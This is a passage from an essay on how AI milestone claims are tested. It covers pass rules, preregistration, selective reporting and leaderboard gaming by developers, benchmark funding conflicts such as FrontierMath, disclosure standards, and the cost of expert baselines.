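Selecting results after the fact is harder to detect. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* notes that rankings of models are fragile because they depend on which benchmarks the evaluator chooses. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent benchmarks, each of which a system without the ability passes half of the time, and announces five passes. Such a system has a 99.4% chance of passing at least five, so the announcement should leave the estimated probability that the system has the ability at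 about 10%, not raise it to 73%. A stricter test does not remove the problem. With a false-pass rate of 5%, a system without the ability has a 64% chance of passing at least one of 20 tests, so a single pass picked from the 20 raises the estimate to about 15% instead of 68%. The full list of results would be far more informative, because a system with the ability would pass about 19 of the 20.

Critics also select which results to share. Someone who tries 1,000 puzzles on a system that fails 1% of them will have about ten failures to post online. Selection by developers can't explain every success, since Astra did well on ARC-AGI-3, whose games ARC Prize had chosen to favour people.

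Evidence from other fields can still support the causal claim by justifying a higher starting probability. Someone persuaded by the *Nature* commentary might start at 50%, and a sceptic at 10%. If the system passes the lenient test, they move to 66% and 17%, and the gap between them widens. If it passes the strict test instead, they move to 95% and 68%. A second strict test, independent of the first, would bring both above 97% if the system passed it too.

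## Who runs the test and what counts as passing

A strict test can persuade a sceptic only if everyone knows beforehand what counts as passing. A test of expert causal reasoning scores eight skills separately, from framing the question to explaining the answer, so the tester needs a rule for combining the scores.

### Three pass rules

Under a minimum rule, the system has to reach the required level on every part. Under an average rule, only the mean score matters, so high scores on some parts can offset low scores on others. Under a count rule, the system has to reach that level on a set number of parts, no matter which ones.

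Suppose a system counts as expert on a skill if it scores at most 5 points below the experts, and the test is large enough that we can ignore chance. The scores are invented.

| Skill | Experts | System | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame the question | 80 | 78 | −2 |
| Choose assumptions | 75 | 72 | −3 |
| Decide identification | 78 | 90 | +12 |
| Design a study | 76 | 74 | −2 |
| Estimate | 82 | 97 | +15 |
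| State uncertainty | 74 | 80 | +6 |
| Abstain | 80 | 45 | −35 |
| Explain | 79 | 83 | +4 |
| Average | 78.0 | 77.4 | −0.6 |

The system passes under the average rule and under a rule of seven out of eight, but fails under the minimum rule because of its abstention score. If that score were zero, its average would drop to 71.8 and it would fail under the average rule too. It would still pass seven out of eight, because that rule doesn't take into account how bad a failure is. A hospital that relied on either pass would get a system that calculates excellently but confidently answers questions that the hospital's records can't settle.

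The average suits a benchmark claim, which is about one total score. The domain claim needs the minimum rule, because it is true only if the system is at expert level on each kind of task listed. A developer who means "most" of the list, as in *Levels of AGI*, is counting the kinds of task passed and should state how many are required.

Read literally, the general claim also requires the system to reach a minimum in every field. But nobody can test every field, and a system as good as the experts will sometimes fail by chance. Suppose the tester picks 20 fields at random and such a system has a 97% chance of passing in each. It will pass in all 20 only 54% of the time, but in at least 18 about 98% of the time. Requiring at least 18 passes is therefore a sensible rule for the first round. The tester should then set new problems in any field where the system failed. A system this good would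 fail twice in a given field less than once in 1,000 times, so a second failure is strong evidence against a claim about "any field".

### Eight tasks out of ten

The best-known rule for judging AGI by the number of tasks passed comes from a bet between Marcus and Brundage. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, published on 30 December 2024, they agreed on ten tasks and bet on whether AI could do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. They wrote that success would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI.

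Ordinary adults might do four of the tasks: following a new film, following a new novel, writing a short biography without making things up, and learning a new video game. Two others, writing legal briefs and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, require professional skill. The last four are at the limit of human ability: writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays worthy of an Oscar, making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

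A system that did all the ordinary and professional tasks would pass six of the ten. To reach eight, it would need at least one prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery, which few human experts ever produce. This supports Forrester's objection that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. Yet a system could also reach eight without being able to follow a film or a novel. According to the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote in September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten.

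Some of the bet's terms would also suit a causal test. Ten separate systems can't split the tasks, though some tailoring is allowed. Marcus and Brundage suggest a limit of about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task. They agreed that both must approve the judges. The weak point is that "Pulitzer-caliber" has no pass mark, so the judges will have to set one after seeing the books. Marcus and Brundage later set a clearer standard for the proofs, 20 correct conversions out of 20.

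### Fixing the rules before the run

A developer can turn a failure into a pass by changing the rules after seeing the scores. If its system trails the human experts by 7 points, the developer can argue that 8 is a reasonable margin. It can also change the harness, allow another attempt, replace a test that went badly, or exclude questions. A system that answers 160 of 200 questions correctly scores 80%, but if the developer excludes 12 of the 40 it got wrong as ambiguous, the score rises to 160 out of 188, or about 85%. The tester should therefore publish the list of tests, the margin, the harness, the number of attempts and the grounds for excluding questions before the run.

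Some researchers already fix their pass criteria before testing. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked its predictions, pass criteria, exact prompts and scoring scripts in a file before collecting any data. Its software also checked the model's identifier after every call and stopped if the identifier had changed. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), whose tests include artificial worlds with confounding, set out in advance what it would claim after each possible result. It also archived a hash of the criteria, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The paper reports the project's first three tests, all of which failed.

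A tester can even register the rules before the system exists. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) registered its protocol on 25 March 2026, including 11 configurations and the rules for excluding answers. It then applied the protocol to six models released later and treated only the first as the confirmatory test. This would work well for causal milestones, because the tester can't choose settings after seeing which ones favor the new model.

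### Picking the best of many results

Suppose a developer has ten equally good variants of a model, each of which would answer 75% of a large supply of causal questions correctly. It tests each variant on a different set of 200 questions. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the highest of the ten scores will be nearly 80% on average. If the developer publishes only that score, it will overstate the model's accuracy by almost 5 points on average, as much as the margin in the example above.

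Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test several variants of a model there privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in the month before it released Llama 4. To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, a difference well within the margin of error, yet four other models ranked between them.

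The usual size of the advantage is uncertain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 variants in another. They disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main remedy, a ban on withdrawing scores after submission, would still be sound.

A developer can also use different variants of a model for different tests. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 "results were fudged a little bit" in this way.

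Scores may change even after publication. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found five altered figures. Astra's rate of false statements on one test went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A rival model's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning tests under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

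It's unclear how much selective reporting distorts benchmark results overall. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes a simulation in which researchers hid about three-quarters of the known scores for 30 models and ranked the models again. Models moved by an average of 3.7 places when scores were hidden at random, and by 5 when high scores were much more likely to stay visible. But *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares nine benchmarks that developers optimise for with ten that they don't, and finds no statistically significant sign of optimisation or strategic reporting. With so few benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a moderate effect. An average over many developers is also weak evidence about whether a particular announcement is selective.

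### Who should administer the test

| Who runs it | Access to the system | Who pays | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Complete, including unreleased versions | The developer | Strong, since it gains from a pass and can hide a failure |
| An outsider | Whatever a customer can buy | The outsider or its donors | Usually weaker, though outsiders may also favour a result |
| Both together | Whatever the developer agrees to provide | Often the developer | Depends on who holds the questions and who decides what to publish |

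Most published results have had no outside check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 100,000 results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Some of these differences may come from different settings, but readers often can't tell, because 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test.

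A joint test is the best choice for a milestone claim if the contract protects the outsider. The developer should provide the system and pay a fee that doesn't depend on the result. The outsider should hold the questions, run the test, and publish the scores whatever they are. The developer may correct factual errors but should have no veto. ARC Prize came close to this with Astra when it published the lower score from its own harness on the same day as the higher one. That run alone cost $26,098, according to TNW, so independent testing can be expensive even before paying human experts.

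Outsiders also need enough time. According to the blog of the software company MindStudio, Apollo Research had only three days for its safety tests of Astra. Three days may be enough to run a set of prepared questions, but it's too short to read the wrong answers and find out why the system failed.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows why the contract matters. Epoch AI announced this mathematics benchmark in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see both the problems and their solutions. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement, and received it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model that December. Epoch explained the ownership and access afterwards in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

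Many of the mathematicians who wrote the FrontierMath problems didn't know that OpenAI had funded the benchmark, and most believed that only Epoch would use their work, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In a reply to the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems.

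None of this shows that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders had no way to check. A developer can also benefit from seeing the questions without training on them, for example by learning which topics to focus on. Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. If a model did much worse on these than on the others, that would be suspicious. But this check can detect only large gaps. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the difference between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the 250 others must exceed about 13 percentage points to be statistically significant.

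Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in a copy from November 2026, states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and still has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch now discloses this arrangement next to the results, along with the exact prompt and the computing limits. It keeps all but twelve of the 338 problems private. Epoch also sells access to the programs that check solutions for a newer collection of open problems, and its *FrontierMath* page for that collection promises everyone the same terms.

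Giving every developer the same advance access to the test questions prevents one from gaining an advantage over another. A comparison with human experts would require giving them the same access too. For a causal test, it's simpler to give nobody advance access. Private questions are becoming more common. TNW reports that the firm Artificial Analysis added more private test sets to its index of model scores in September 2026 to prevent gaming.

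### What the report must disclose

Others can check a milestone claim only if the report describes the test in enough detail. Most items in STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, apply to tests of causal reasoning, including many that don't concern human baselines.

| Subject | What to disclose for a causal claim |
|---|---|
| Claim | The ability claimed, the results that would have refuted the claim, and whether the developer registered them in advance |
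| Questions | Their number and format, a sample question with an answer, and the checks on the answer key |
| Marking | Who marked and how far they agreed; if a model marked, which one and how its marks compare with people's |
| System | The exact version, the prompts and tools, and any active safeguards |
| Scores | Averages, uncertainty, number of runs, and results under other settings |
| Interpretation | Any notable disagreement about what the results mean |

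Safeguards are on the list because they can lower a score for reasons unrelated to ability. For instance, a system might refuse to analyse an outbreak of poisoning.

Developers often leave even simple details out of their reports. Reuel and Hardy noticed that OpenAI's report on Astra didn't give the number of questions in an internal test of false statements. Model releases also don't give confidence intervals for benchmark gains, according to *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026). *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that developers can fill some gaps by copying details, such as the number of questions, from the benchmark's original paper.

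A milestone claim needs three disclosures that are not on STREAM's checklist: who funded the test and who saw the questions beforehand, how many variants and other tests the developer tried, and what the runs cost. If the questions must stay secret, the developer can show them to an independent third party and include that party's statement in the report, as McCaslin and colleagues advise for sensitive details.

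### What an expert arm costs

Experts are the main extra expense of a fair comparison. Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of passing a system that is exactly as good as the experts, with a 5-point margin. If experts' scores have a standard deviation of 8 points and each expert answers 63 different questions, about 24 experts are enough, provided the system answers all 1,512 questions. At $200 an hour, the rate in STREAM's invented example, the costs might be as follows.

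| Item | Assumption | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qualifying test | 40 candidates, 1 hour each | $8,000 |
| Expert answers | 24 people, 63 questions, 20 minutes each | $100,800 |
| Marking | 3,024 answers, two markers, 6 minutes each | $120,960 |
| Writing and checking | 300 hours, with a program generating the data | $60,000 |
| Administration and analysis | 250 hours | $50,000 |
| Total | | about $340,000 |

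The cost depends most on the time per question. Epoch estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours. If causal problems took four hours instead of 20 minutes, each expert would need 252 hours, and the experts' pay alone would total about $1.2 million.

Testing a domain claim that covers all eight skills costs even more, because the system has to pass eight times. For an 80% chance of passing all eight, the tester would need about 45 experts per skill, at a total cost of around $4 million. If the same 45 people took every part, each would spend 168 hours on the questions, or about four working weeks. A large developer could afford this but might struggle to find 45 specialists who can each spare a month.

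### When a result expires

A result applies to the version that was tested. Developers often update a model without changing its public name, and Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one customers could use. After any change to the model or its standard harness, the developer should not cite the old result for the new version until the tester has repeated at least part of the test. If the repeat uses 200 fresh questions for each version and scores are around 85%, the tester would reliably notice only a fall of about 10 percentage points or more.

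If questions leak after the run, the old result stands, but nobody should use those questions to test a later model. If they leaked before the run, the result is void unless the tester can identify the affected questions and enough others remain to support the claim.

When an answer key is corrected, the tester must rescore the answers but may not need to rerun the test. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in the second version of FrontierMath. A tester who has kept every answer from the system and the experts can mark them again, as long as the wording of the questions hasn't changed.

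The expert baseline also becomes outdated as analysts adopt new methods and software. If a developer claims in 2030 that its system matches epidemiologists, it should compare the system with epidemiologists using the methods and software of that year.
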